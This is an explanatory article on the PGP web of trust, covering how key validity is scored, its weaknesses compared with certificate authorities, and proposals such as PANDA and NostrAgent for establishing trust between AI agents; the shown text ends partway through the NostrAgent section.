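# The PGP Web of Trust and Identity Verification for AI Agents

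## How PGP decides whether a key is genuine

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) is a program for encrypting and signing email and files. Phil Zimmermann released version 1.0 in 1991. Version 2.0, released in September 1992, introduced the web of trust, a method for deciding without a central authority whether a cryptographic key belongs to the person named on it. Each user chooses whom to trust to vouch for keys, and the program uses those people's signatures to determine which other keys to accept. GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG), a free program compatible with PGP, still uses this method. People have since proposed it for identifying AI agents (software that uses an AI model to plan and act for a person or organisation), for showing that a contributor to an online project is human, and for establishing where a piece of content came from.

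Anyone who receives signed content may want to know who holds the key, whether the holder behaves well, and whether the holder made the content. The web of trust addresses only the first question.

### Keys and signatures

Older ciphers encrypt and decrypt a message with the same key, so the two parties must first share that key over a secure channel. Zimmermann observed in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (1994) that people who already have such a channel have little need of cryptography. Public-key cryptography instead gives each person a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone, because knowing it does not help an attacker work out the private key. Only Alice's private key can decrypt a message encrypted with her public key.

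The key pair also works in reverse, which makes digital signatures possible. When Alice signs a letter, PGP first computes a message digest, a short number (128 bits in the early versions) that changes if anyone alters the letter. It then encrypts the digest with her private key and attaches the result. The recipient's software decrypts the digest with Alice's public key, computes a new digest from the letter and compares the two. If they match, somebody with Alice's private key signed exactly this text.

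A valid signature does not prove that Alice made it, because a thief who copies her private key and learns her pass phrase can sign as her. The date on a signature is also weak evidence, because it comes from the signer's own computer clock. Zimmermann (1992), in *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*, suggested that a notary could countersign with a trustworthy timestamp and record the signature in a public log. He thought any disinterested party might do this, without a central authority.

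A public key is a long number with a label attached, which PGP calls a user ID and which usually holds a name and an email address. Whoever generates the key types in the user ID, so nothing stops Charlie from typing Alice's name.

Zimmermann described an attack using a bulletin board, the dial-up forerunner of a web forum. You download what looks like Alice's key and use it to encrypt a letter to her. But Charlie has broken into the board and posted a key of his own under Alice's name. He can now read your letter, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and send it on, so that neither of you notices. He can also sign messages as Alice, and those signatures will appear valid to anyone who has the false key. Zimmermann called this problem "the Achilles' heel of public key cryptography", and much of PGP's complexity went into solving it.

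### Vouching for a key

The surest way to know that a key is Alice's is to get it from her in person. If she lives far away but you would know her voice, you can check the key by telephone. PGP can display a key's fingerprint, a 16-byte digest of the public key. In *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*, Zimmermann (1994) advised users to read the fingerprint aloud to the owner while she compares it with the one on her own screen. He advised against emailing it, since an attacker can intercept and change an email. He also noted that some people printed their key's fingerprint on their business cards.

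If you cannot reach Alice, a mutual friend, David, can act as an introducer. He has a genuine copy of Alice's public key and uses his own private key to sign it together with her name. This creates a key signature, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to the person named on it. If you already have a genuine copy of David's public key, you can check his signature, which Charlie cannot forge.

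Zimmermann required stronger evidence for signing a key than for using one. David's signature on Alice's key is enough for you to write to her, but not for you to sign the key yourself, because other people will rely on your signature and it should reflect firsthand knowledge.

Now suppose that David does this for everybody. Users then need a good copy of only his key to check every key he has signed. An organisation that provides this service is a certificate authority (CA). A large authority can also delegate by signing the keys of subordinate authorities, which then sign users' keys. To check a user's key, software follows the chain of signatures upwards until it reaches the trust anchor, the key that it accepts without further proof. Web browsers work this way, using a list of authorities that the browser's maker supplies and few people ever look at.

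Zimmermann thought that authorities suited large, centrally run companies and government bodies, but he was writing for other people. The main rival at the time, an internet standard named Privacy Enhanced Mail, depended on a hierarchy of authorities that, in his view, dictated whom each user had to trust. He wanted users to make that choice themselves, and wrote that PGP "is for people who prefer to pack their own parachutes". He also thought that friends vouching for friends was closer to how people deal with one another.

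Zimmermann and the cryptographer Jon Callas later named these ways of accepting a key in a chapter of the book *Beautiful Security*. Under direct trust, you accept Alice's key because Alice gave it to you. Under hierarchical trust, you accept it because someone you regard as an authority on keys has signed it. Under cumulative trust, you accept it once several pieces of evidence, each perhaps too weak alone, add up to enough. PGP's web of trust is cumulative, but it also allows the other two. When you sign a key yourself, you record direct trust, and when you rely entirely on one introducer, you have a small hierarchy.

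### Validity and trust

PGP stores other people's public keys in a file called the key ring and records the validity and trust of each key separately. Validity is PGP's assessment of whether the key belongs to its claimed owner. Trust is the user's setting for how far to rely on that owner's signatures on other keys. Zimmermann and Callas concede in *Trust, Validity, and Authority*, an extract from their chapter published by O'Reilly, that even the people who know the model best sometimes confuse the two.

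You tell PGP whom you trust, and PGP calculates which keys are valid. Zimmermann gave users four trust settings: unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted ("partly" below) and completely trusted ("fully" below). PGP recognises your own key by finding the matching private key on your machine, and treats it as valid without anyone's signature. Your key is the trust anchor, from which every chain of key signatures starts, whereas with a certificate authority the anchor is somebody else's key.

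Trusting someone in PGP means more than believing they are honest. Zimmermann also asked users to judge whether the person understands how keys work and uses good judgement in signing them. An honest but careless friend makes a poor introducer. PGP keeps your trust setting for a key's owner private by leaving it out when you copy the key from your key ring to give to someone else.

Signing a key means vouching for who owns it, not for the owner's character. Zimmermann pointed out that you could sign a sociopath's key without risking your credibility, as long as you were certain the key was his. Other people would then accept the key as his, but they would have no more reason to trust him than before.

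Trust in PGP does not pass from one person to the next. Zimmermann trusted a friend not to lie, and that friend, who was gullible, trusted the President not to lie, but this did not mean that Zimmermann trusted the President. Similarly, you may rely on Alice's key signatures, and Alice may rely on Charlie's, without your having to rely on Charlie's. A chain of signatures can still establish that a key is valid, but under the original rules you must have approved every introducer in the chain.

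### The scoring rule

PGP decides whether a key is genuine by scoring the signatures attached to it. A signature from a fully trusted introducer adds two points, a signature from a partly trusted introducer adds one, and any other signature adds none. The key is valid if it scores at least two points. A signature counts only if the introducer's own key is valid. Otherwise, someone could create a key in a trusted introducer's name and use it to vouch for other keys.

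Suppose you have met Alice, Bob and Dan and signed their keys. Your signature makes all three keys valid. You know Dan is careful, so you trust him fully as an introducer. You are less sure about Alice and Bob, so you trust each only partly. You then download keys for Hal, Gil and Jon, whom you have never met.

Hal's key carries signatures from Alice and Bob. Each signature is worth one point, and the total of two makes the key valid. Gil's key has only Alice's signature, and one point is not enough. Jon's key has only Dan's signature, but that signature is worth two points, so the key is valid.

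Jon's key is now valid, but his signatures on other keys count for nothing until you decide how much to trust him as an introducer. If he has signed Kay's key, marking him as partly trusted gives her key one point, and marking him as fully trusted makes it valid. You may know Gil by reputation and mark him as fully trusted, but PGP will ignore his signatures until there is better evidence that the key bearing his name is his.

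The thresholds in this example are the PGP 2.x defaults. Zimmermann listed them in the manual for version 2.0 as one completely trusted introducer or two marginally trusted ones, and the 1994 manual for version 2.6.2 has the same figures. Users could change them, which he described as tuning PGP's skepticism. GnuPG requires either one full signature or three partial ones, according to its option text as quoted in *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*, a request to the developers of Sequoia PGP, a newer program. The Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* gives the same thresholds as GnuPG's option text.

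For Hal, the change is decisive:

| Key | Signatures from | PGP 2.x defaults | GnuPG defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | Alice (partly trusted), Bob (partly trusted) | Valid | Not valid; needs one more partial signature |
| Gil | Alice (partly trusted) | Not valid | Not valid; needs two more partial signatures |
| Jon | Dan (fully trusted) | Valid | Valid |

Hal, his key and his friends are the same in both columns. To make his key valid in GnuPG, you could find a third partly trusted introducer who has signed it, raise Alice or Bob to full trust, check the key with Hal and sign it yourself, or lower the threshold to two. A "valid" key has therefore passed a test set by the user or by the programmer who chose the defaults, so two careful people with identical key rings can reach different results for the same key.

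A little algebra covers the other settings. Let C be the number of full signatures that would suffice by themselves, and M the number of partial ones. A weighted score accepts a key with f full and p partial signatures when

f/C + p/M ≥ 1.

With C = 1 and M = 2, this is the two-point rule. In some descriptions, PGP instead accepts a key when either f ≥ C or p ≥ M. The two versions give the same result as long as C is 1, because a single full signature is enough under both. They can differ under stricter settings, such as the two full or three partial signatures Zimmermann mentioned. A key with one full and two partial signatures then scores 1/2 + 2/3, or 7/6, so it passes the weighted rule even though it meets neither threshold separately.

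The points reflect what you think of the signer and don't measure how carefully the signer checked a particular key. GnuPG's *How to change the configuration* describes a partial remedy. A signer can record a level from 0 to 3, where 1 means no check, 2 a casual check and 3 an extensive one, such as meeting the owner and inspecting a passport. By default GnuPG disregards signatures at level 1. But it always accepts level 0, which makes no particular claim and is what signers get unless they choose otherwise. So a signature made without any check still counts unless the signer admits this by choosing level 1.

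Both programs also limit the length of a chain. Zimmermann set PGP's default at four levels of introducers, with a maximum of eight. At zero, there are no introducers, and you must sign every key yourself before you use it. At one, introducers can vouch for keys, but you must have signed each introducer's key. GnuPG's default of five is probably equivalent to PGP's four, because PGP counts the introducers between your key and the key in question, while GnuPG counts the steps from one key to the other. Four introducers make a chain of five signatures, or five steps.

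How much protection this limit adds is unclear. Under the original rules, you have approved every introducer along the way, so a long chain does not make you rely on strangers' judgement, although each link adds another chance for a mistake. *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option* treats the limit as a way to save computing time and questions whether Sequoia needed one, since its search was fast enough without it.

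### Extended introducers

Approving every introducer yourself is manageable among friends but a burden in a large organisation where people constantly join and leave. The Linux Foundation gives this as the reason later versions of PGP let users delegate the task. They do this with trust signatures, which PGP supported from version 5 onwards. A user who signs Ruth's key in the ordinary way certifies that it belongs to her. With a trust signature, the user also certifies that Ruth's own signatures should be trusted, and can let her appoint other introducers. A person with that power is called an extended introducer.

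OpenPGP, the public standard that PGP-compatible programs follow, uses levels to express how much power a signature gives a key's owner to vouch for other keys. Level 0 is an ordinary key signature. Level 1 makes the owner an introducer. Level 2 allows the owner to appoint introducers at level 1, and higher levels extend the chain further. The signature also carries a trust amount. The standard recommends 120 for full trust and 60 for partial trust, the same two-to-one ratio as in the original points.

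Suppose Ruth is your company's security officer. You check her key and sign it at level 2, with full trust. Ruth signs the key of Omar, who runs the Berlin office, at level 1, also with full trust. Omar signs the key of Lena, a new colleague, with an ordinary signature. Your software now accepts Lena's key, although you have never heard of Omar. Under the 1992 rules, Ruth's signature would only have made Omar's key valid, and his signature on Lena's key would not have counted until you had decided how much to trust him.

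This is convenient, but it creates a hierarchy in which Ruth acts as a certificate authority and Omar as a subordinate one. Trust now passes down the chain, unlike in the example of the gullible friend and the President, because you have agreed in advance to rely on whomever Ruth relies on. If she appoints someone careless in Berlin, everyone who signed her key at level 2 will accept that person's mistakes.

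GnuPG uses the web of trust together with trust signatures by default, and offers the PGP 2 rules as a separate "classic" model. Sequoia PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), a draft specification for the calculation, lists questions that RFC 4880, the standard then in force, left open, such as what to do when the same signer attaches different trust signatures to different user IDs on one key. Programs that resolve such cases differently can disagree about whether a key is valid.

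The part of Zimmermann's design that survives is each user's choice of where the hierarchy begins. Sequoia PGP describes every user in the web of trust as having their own set of roots, and software may combine several paths from those roots when no single path provides enough evidence. You can stop trusting Ruth at any time, or trust her only partly and require someone else to vouch for a key as well. The value of that freedom depends on whether people use it. If the company sets up every employee's computer with Ruth's key already signed at level 2, Ruth is in effect the staff's certificate authority.

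## Weaknesses of the web of trust compared with certificate authorities

Users who choose their own introducers can accept a stranger's key only if a chain of signatures leads from those introducers to the stranger, and often no such chain exists. Certificate authorities solve this problem and several others, but each solution has drawbacks.

### Strangers with no path between them

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, measured how many keys such chains could reach. They downloaded a complete December 2009 snapshot of the keyservers, the public directories to which PGP users upload keys. They treated each key as a point and each signature as an arrow from the signer's key to the signed key, removed expired and revoked keys, and looked for chains of arrows.

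The snapshot held 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 valid ones had ever given or received a valid signature. The largest group in which every key had a chain of signatures to every other contained about 45,000 keys, which was 14% of the keys with signatures and less than 2% of all keys on the servers. A user in this group could also reach about 92,000 keys outside it. Most other users could check few or no strangers' keys. In January 1996, about two thirds of keys already had no signature from any other key, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*.

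Verification worked better inside the large group but was still limited. The average distance from a key to the others was between four and seven signatures, and GnuPG follows chains of at most five. Most keys had signatures from only one or two others, too few to meet GnuPG's requirement of three partly trusted introducers, so they needed a signature from someone the user trusted fully. These figures give an upper limit on what users could verify, because they don't account for whom each user trusts.

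The 2% figure probably understates how well the system served active users, since keyservers also hold abandoned keys and many people have several keys. The group was also sturdy, as about 40,000 keys still had chains to one another after Ulrich and colleagues deleted its 240 best-connected keys. They also found clusters that partly matched countries and organisations, and concluded that the web of trust works best over short distances, among people who sign keys often. Zimmermann and Callas likewise thought the original model suited fairly small communities.

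With a certificate authority, one signature on a website's key is enough for every visitor. However, web users depend on organisations they did not choose, and an authority's mistake can affect all of them. PGP users can have authorities too. The German publisher Heise ran one that had signed 23,813 keys, and Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from such an authority.

### Revocations that do not arrive

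Suppose a thief copies Alice's private key. She can sign a revocation and upload it to a keyserver, but she cannot notify everyone who holds her public key, because nobody has a list of them. Their software will go on accepting the stolen key until it retrieves the revocation from a keyserver. Signing a revocation also requires her private key, so if she has forgotten her pass phrase and did not prepare a revocation in advance, she cannot revoke the key.

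An expiry date limits the damage, but signatures can fail when owners forget to renew their keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that expired public keys were the main reason for signature failures in the software registries it examined.

A certificate combines a key with an authority's signed statement of whose key it is. Authorities publish lists of revoked certificates, and some also answer browsers' queries about individual certificates. A query reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting. Browsers have also generally continued to the site if no answer comes, so an attacker who can block the query defeats the check. The industry has therefore moved towards certificates that expire quickly. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate from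 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 in March 2029. Web servers can renew certificates automatically, but web of trust users who verify keys by meeting to compare fingerprints are unlikely to meet again every 47 days.

### A public record of who knows whom

A key signature names the signer and the key's owner, and usually carries a date. Zimmermann wanted people to sign only on firsthand knowledge, so a signature on a keyserver suggests that two people have met. Anyone can collect these signatures and map a social network. Ulrich and colleagues did so using email domains and dates. In about 40% of the clusters they found with one method, the signatures had been made within 30 days of each other. This could reflect keysigning parties, where people check each other's identity and exchange signatures.

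The data is easy to get. Netzschleuder's *pgp_strong*, a public dataset for network researchers, contains the largest connected group of keys from November 2009. Each key has a user ID, which usually gives a name and email address. People who signed a friend's key in the 1990s probably did not expect this, and the traditional keyservers never delete anything.

GnuPG users can keep a signature on their own machine, but then it doesn't help anyone else verify the key. A website's certificate reveals only the site's name and the authority that issued it, not who is friends with whom. But authorities now publish nearly all such certificates, so a company may reveal an unannounced product's name by getting a certificate for the product's website.

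### Unwanted signatures and the 2019 flooding

Anyone could sign Alice's key and upload the result without asking her. Zimmermann and Callas called the abuse of this "signature harassment." Hansen's *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* explains why Alice could not remove the signatures. In the early 1990s, PGP's supporters feared that governments would force keyserver operators to replace people's keys, so they designed the servers to add information but never delete it, and to compare records so that each could restore whatever another had lost. Revoking a signature adds a second signature and leaves the first in place.

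In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers used this design against Hansen and another well-known OpenPGP contributor, Daniel Kahn Gillmor. *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network* (Wolf and Ortega-Arjona, 2024) describes how an attacker generates thousands of throwaway keys, signs the victim's key with each and uploads the result. Each signature is roughly 500 bytes, so 10,000 add about 5 megabytes to a key that is normally a few kilobytes.

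Hansen's key received nearly 150,000 signatures, and GnuPG became unusable whenever it had to process them. *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* reports that Gillmor's key had about 55,000. With that key on the machine, checking one of his signatures on a software release took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Hansen worried most about Linux systems, which use OpenPGP signatures to verify updates. An attacker who flooded a supplier's key could stop its customers from installing security fixes.

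GnuPG itself caused some of the damage. Neal Walfield (2019), a developer of Sequoia, found that Sequoia imported Hansen's flooded key in 5.1 seconds and encrypted a message to it in 1.1 seconds. But even with faster software, Hansen had no way to remove the signatures.

GnuPG's maintainer, Koch (2019), responded within two weeks by announcing in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* that the program would by default ignore other people's signatures on keys it fetched from keyservers. Koch acknowledged in a note with the code, reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk* (2019), that keyservers could then no longer supply keys for the web of trust. The day after the release, Schwartz (2019) reported in *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman* that the new version had broken pacman, the program that installs software on Arch Linux.

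Other developers had just launched a new keyserver, running software called Hagrid. It publishes a name and email address only after the owner confirms the address, and it leaves out other people's signatures unless the owner has approved them. This stopped the flooding but also removed most of the evidence the web of trust depends on. The service is also centrally run.

It also created a new gap in revocation. If a key's owner has not confirmed an address, Hagrid distributes the key's revocation without the name attached, and GnuPG refuses to import a key that has no name. GnuPG's developers rejected a patch for this in March 2020, though several Linux distributions include it. Users of an unpatched copy may never receive the revocation.

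A less drastic solution is to keep the old network but require key owners to approve each signature added to their keys. Gillmor proposed this in a draft standard, *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores*, and Wolf and Ortega-Arjona tested it on five keyservers holding 500 keys. The attack made keys grow under the old rules but failed under the new ones. The attacker could still fill an owner's mailbox with approval requests, but the owner can delete them.

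Website certificates avoid the problem because each carries a single signature, from the authority that issued it. The website sends the certificate to visitors, so strangers cannot add signatures to it. The single signature also means that a browser cannot require two partly trusted authorities to vouch for the same certificate.

### What users manage to do

The web of trust also requires a lot of effort from its users. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail, on ten pairs of friends, all university students. Working in separate rooms, one friend had to email encrypted tax details and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code. Each pair had up to 45 minutes and could search the internet for help.

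One pair succeeded, and it needed the full 45 minutes. It was also the only pair in which someone had already learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, so the recipient could not read it. One participant sent his friend his private key and its password. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

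Researchers disagree about why people struggle to use PGP. In the first study of the problem, Whitten and Tygar's *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), only four of 12 participants managed to sign and encrypt an email in 90 minutes, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, according to a 2006 paper by Sheng and colleagues. Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface design, whereas Simson Garfinkel blamed PGP's way of certifying keys. The 2015 test cannot settle the disagreement, because its task did not involve trust settings. Eight of its ten pairs did not understand what the public and private keys were for. The sample was only 20 students, but people who cannot exchange keys are not equipped to judge how carefully a friend signs other people's keys.

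Browsers check certificates automatically, so users don't have to decide which ones to trust, but this also makes them unlikely to notice a bad one. Some tools now offer software developers similar help through identity-based signing, in which the developer logs in to an existing account and the system ties the signature to that identity. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) tracked usability problems in five groups of such tools. Problems with Cosign declined in nine of 11 categories, but problems with OpenPubKey increased in four.

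### How many introducers an attacker must win

In a Sybil attack, somebody creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. PGP resists this attack because it counts only signatures from keys you have marked as introducers. Suppose Mallory makes a key in Bob's name and signs it with 10,000 other keys of her own. Your software gives the false key a score of zero if you have not marked any of those 10,000 as an introducer. Ulrich and colleagues considered the attack unlikely to work because users set trust by hand and would hardly give it to strangers. The attackers who flooded keys with worthless signatures in 2019 succeeded only because they wanted to break the software rather than make it accept a false key.

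To make you accept the false key, Mallory needs signatures on it from people you already trust, which she can get, for instance, by showing them a forged passport or stealing their private keys. One signature is enough if you fully trust the introducer who made it. If you trust your introducers only partly, she needs two under the PGP 2.x defaults and three under GnuPG's.

The difference can be large. Suppose Mallory tries to fool all 20 of your introducers, and each independently has a 1% chance of falling for it. If you trust all 20 fully, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If you trust them all partly, her chance of getting enough signatures is about 1.7% under the PGP 2.x rule and 0.1% under GnuPG's.

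In practice, introducers' mistakes are not independent, because one good forged ID could fool everyone at a keysigning party. A rule that requires three signatures also rejects all honest keys with only one or two, which was most of them in 2009.

Mallory can also exploit the fact that PGP counts keys rather than people. If you partly trust two keys that belong to the same person, that person's signatures count twice. With trust signatures, Mallory can also target anyone whom Ruth, the company's security officer, has appointed as an introducer.

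### When an authority fails

A browser fully trusts every authority on its list, so an attacker needs to fool or break into only one. In January 2001 somebody posing as a Microsoft employee persuaded VeriSign, then a leading authority, to issue two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation". The holder could have used them to sign malicious software and pass it off as Microsoft's. VeriSign revoked the certificates, but they did not state where to find its list of revocations, so Windows could not check it and Microsoft had to send its customers an update. A careless signer at a keysigning party can make the same mistake, but everyone who used Windows relied on VeriSign to verify identities.

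The breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, did more harm. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Google was not a DigiNotar customer, but any listed authority could vouch for any website. Somebody used the certificate to intercept traffic between Google and around 300,000 users in Iran, according to an estimate by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated. The interception was discovered in late August, when Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in record of the keys to expect for Google's sites, warned a user in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt in September.

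Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, in which an authority submits each certificate to several independent public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without enough timestamps, so an intruder must publish a false certificate to use it. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Zimmermann had suggested a similar idea in 1992, a notary with a public log.

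Users don't have to trust the log operator's claim that the record is complete. The log computes a digest of every certificate, then of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains. Changing or removing an old entry would change that final digest, and outsiders who had saved it would notice. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 digests.

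Chrome has required logging for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox began to enforce it in 2025. Logging exposes false certificates but does not prevent them, and it works only if somebody checks the logs. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, the first in February 2024. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare had missed them for more than a year. It found no sign that anyone had misused them, and Microsoft was the only major browser or operating system maker that trusted Fina.

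### Why browsers adopted authorities all the same

An online shop and its customers are usually strangers, and a customer's browser has to accept or reject the shop's key within a fraction of a second. Under the web of trust, the browser would have to search for a chain of signatures that probably did not exist, using trust settings that the customer had probably never made. With certificate authorities, as Wolf and Ortega-Arjona explain, the web server sends its whole chain of certificates when the connection opens, so the browser doesn't have to search for one.

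With certificate authorities, the work of obtaining certificates falls on website owners, who have a commercial reason to do it. Verification is also simpler than vouching for a person, because an authority can automatically test whether an applicant controls a web address. Finally, browser makers can remove a bad authority for all their users at once, as they did with DigiNotar. Nobody has that power in PGP. This protected its users from a single failure on DigiNotar's scale, but it also meant nobody could clean up the keyservers in 2019.

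### The present state of PGP

In December 2025, researchers Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter published 14 security flaws on the website gpg.fail. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Responses to gpg.fail* that 11 of them affected GnuPG. One of these could corrupt the computer's memory and might have let an attacker run code on it. Koch, a GnuPG developer, called it "the only serious bug from their list", and his team had fixed it in GnuPG's newest release series in November. Groves disagreed with critics who dismissed attacks that depend on a user's mistake, and argued that software should protect people from their own errors.

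These flaws are in the software rather than in the web of trust itself. The abstract of the researchers' talk, posted by C3VOC, the conference's video team, attributes them to implementation errors, for example in the code that reads data, and not to the mathematics. Some could still affect the web of trust. For example, one bug listed on Openwall (2025), a security mailing list, may make GnuPG fall back on SHA-1, an outdated digest method, when it checks key signatures. If an attacker could forge an introducer's signature that way, they would not need to fool the introducer. Developers can fix such bugs with an update, but an update can't connect two strangers who have no chain of signatures between them.

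Participation in the web of trust is limited, and only a small subset of keys benefits fully, according to *DKVE* (2026), a proposal for checking keys in messaging apps through a user's contacts. Even where signatures are common, they often come from a platform. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined signed contributions to software projects and linked 39 million author names to 586,011 keys. Two shared platform keys accounted for 95.9% of these links. The key with more links belongs to the code-hosting site GitHub, which uses it to sign changes that people make through its website. Such a signature shows that GitHub processed the change, but readers have to rely on GitHub to identify who made it.

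Some communities still run their own webs of trust, although a participant in a discussion Foxboron started after gpg.fail said that the Linux kernel's was due for replacement. Wolf and González Quiroga explain in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* that a central authority did not fit the flat organisation of Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers, and that an unmanaged web of trust was not enough by itself. Debian's members therefore sign one another's keys, and the project maintains the official collection of keys it accepts.

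## Webs of trust between AI agents

Debian's members can meet and check passports before signing one another's keys, but an AI agent has no passport, and a signer must first decide what the agent's key identifies.

### What an agent's key stands for

Suppose a company tells its payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* to explain why agents from different organisations need to recognise one another. The payment agent has to work out whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier or to an impostor with a similar web address. Two commonly used protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents, but neither establishes who an agent is.

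The invoicing agent's key could stand for its operator, the supplier. A valid signature then shows that the request came from someone with the supplier's key, whatever software produced it. The key could instead stand for a particular model and version, in which case the supplier would need a new key whenever it changed the model. Such a key alone would not identify the supplier, because thousands of companies may run the same model. Or the key could stand for one running copy of the agent. The supplier could then shut out a single compromised copy and leave the rest working, but a copy may exist for only a few seconds, which is too short for anyone to check its key by hand.

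*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws similar distinctions and adds that a credential can also describe the agent's configuration, meaning its instructions and tools, and the authority delegated to it. The paper warns that confusing these leads to the wrong safeguards. For example, an operator can start hundreds of copies that all present the same credential, and other agents cannot tell them apart unless special hardware ties the credential to one machine. The engineers who write internet standards have not settled the question. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force they discussed the difference between a piece of software and a running instance of it.

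### PANDA and trust within n steps

In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) describe a network in which agents from different organisations find one another and form teams. They wanted to avoid a central authority because it could become a bottleneck and independent organisations might not all trust it. They name PGP as their inspiration and believe they are the first to use a web of trust to govern agents built on language models.

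A new agent needs a certificate from at least one existing member. The member first obtains proof of the newcomer's identity outside the network, for instance at a keysigning party. It then signs a certificate containing the newcomer's public key, its identity, the capabilities it advertises and the time of issue. The proof concerns only identity, so the member signs for capabilities it has not checked. The certificate has no field for a model version or an expiry date, so it stays valid if the operator replaces the model.

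Each agent chooses a trust anchor and a depth limit, n. It can anchor on itself, as a PGP user does, or on one of the founding agents, which certify one another when the network starts. The set of agents it trusts then grows one step at a time:

T₀ = {the anchor}

Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ plus every agent with a valid certificate from a member of Tₖ₋₁

The agent trusts everyone in Tₙ, which means everyone it can reach from the anchor through at most n certifications.

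Laws and Nita-Rotaru simulated a network with five founders. Over one minute, 1,000 agents joined, each with certificates from two existing members picked at random. For another 30 seconds, about one agent joined and one left every second. With a founder as anchor and a depth of 3, an agent trusted nearly 70% of live agents on average. With itself as anchor, it trusted nearly 100 agents, or about 10%.

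The higher figure comes from the more centralised setting, where everybody anchors on the founders and the founders act much like certificate authorities. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in a real network. Choosing certifiers at random creates links across the whole network, whereas PGP users formed clusters. Every simulated agent also had two certificates, while most PGP keys had no signature from anyone else.

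Laws and Nita-Rotaru suggest asking for two certificates per agent, which is also Debian's number, because going from one to two helped more than going from two to three in further runs reported in the appendices. With one certificate per agent and one founder, an agent anchored on the founder trusted only about 100 others at depth 3, though it is unclear how much of the drop came from having fewer founders. In a network of 2,000 agents, each agent trusted more agents but a smaller share of the total.

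They also report "precision" above 99% in every setting. Precision here is the share of trusted agents that were still running. A dishonest agent counts as a success as long as it stays online, so the figure doesn't measure how often trust was justified.

### One compromised certifier

PGP separates validity from trust, so a genuine key does not make its owner an introducer. PANDA's formula removes that separation. In the earlier example, PGP ignored Jon's signature on Kay's key until you decided to rely on him, but PANDA would treat Kay as trusted at once if she was within the depth limit. It is as if every PGP user gave everyone they certified a trust signature that let them appoint further introducers.

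Suppose every agent in a network uses the same founder as its anchor, with a depth of 3, and Mallory takes over an agent two steps from that founder. She can create 10,000 false agents and certify them all, and every other agent will trust them. Her certificate is enough because the formula requires only one, although the simulation gave each newcomer two. If her agent is one step from the founder, the false agents can certify more false agents.

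A larger network gives Mallory more targets. Suppose 100 agents are close enough to the anchor to certify others, and each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 63%, compared with 18% for the 20 fully trusted PGP introducers in the earlier example.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru did not test this attack in their main experiments or appendices. The extra trust experiments vary only the number of certificates, founders and agents. A formal check of the protocols covers team formation and recovery from failures. In other experiments, they made agents crash or return irrelevant search results, but not certify a false agent. PANDA replaced the faulty agents and finished the tasks.

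They do not describe a way to revoke a certificate either. Members can broadcast a message removing an agent that has stopped responding, but an agent that learns of its removal can cancel it by announcing itself again. This is sensible after a network fault, but it also lets Mallory rejoin. A private list of approved certifiers, like PGP's trust settings, would limit the damage, but each agent would then trust far fewer others.

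### NostrAgent and trust that fades

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a prototype in which agents vouch for one another without a central authority, as PGP users do, though the paper doesn't cite PGP. The prototype uses Nostr, a network of independent servers called relays, which store and forward signed messages but cannot forge them. An agent can publish an attestation that another agent has a capability, such as weather forecasting, with a confidence weight between 0 and 1. Each operator chooses the anchors from which its agent's search starts. The software follows chains of attestations from these anchors for up to four steps, reducing trust with each step.

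To score one path of k steps, the software multiplies the weights together and applies a decay factor d once for each step:

s = dᵏ × w₁ × w₂ × … × wₖ

It then combines the scores of all m paths to the same agent:

trust = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₘ)

Suppose your agent is considering a weather service it has never used. It can reach the service by a two-step path through Ana's agent, with weights of 0.9 and 0.8. At the default decay of 0.5, the path scores 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.18. If a second path through Ben's agent has the same weights, the combined score is 1 − 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.33. A single one-step path with full confidence scores 0.5.

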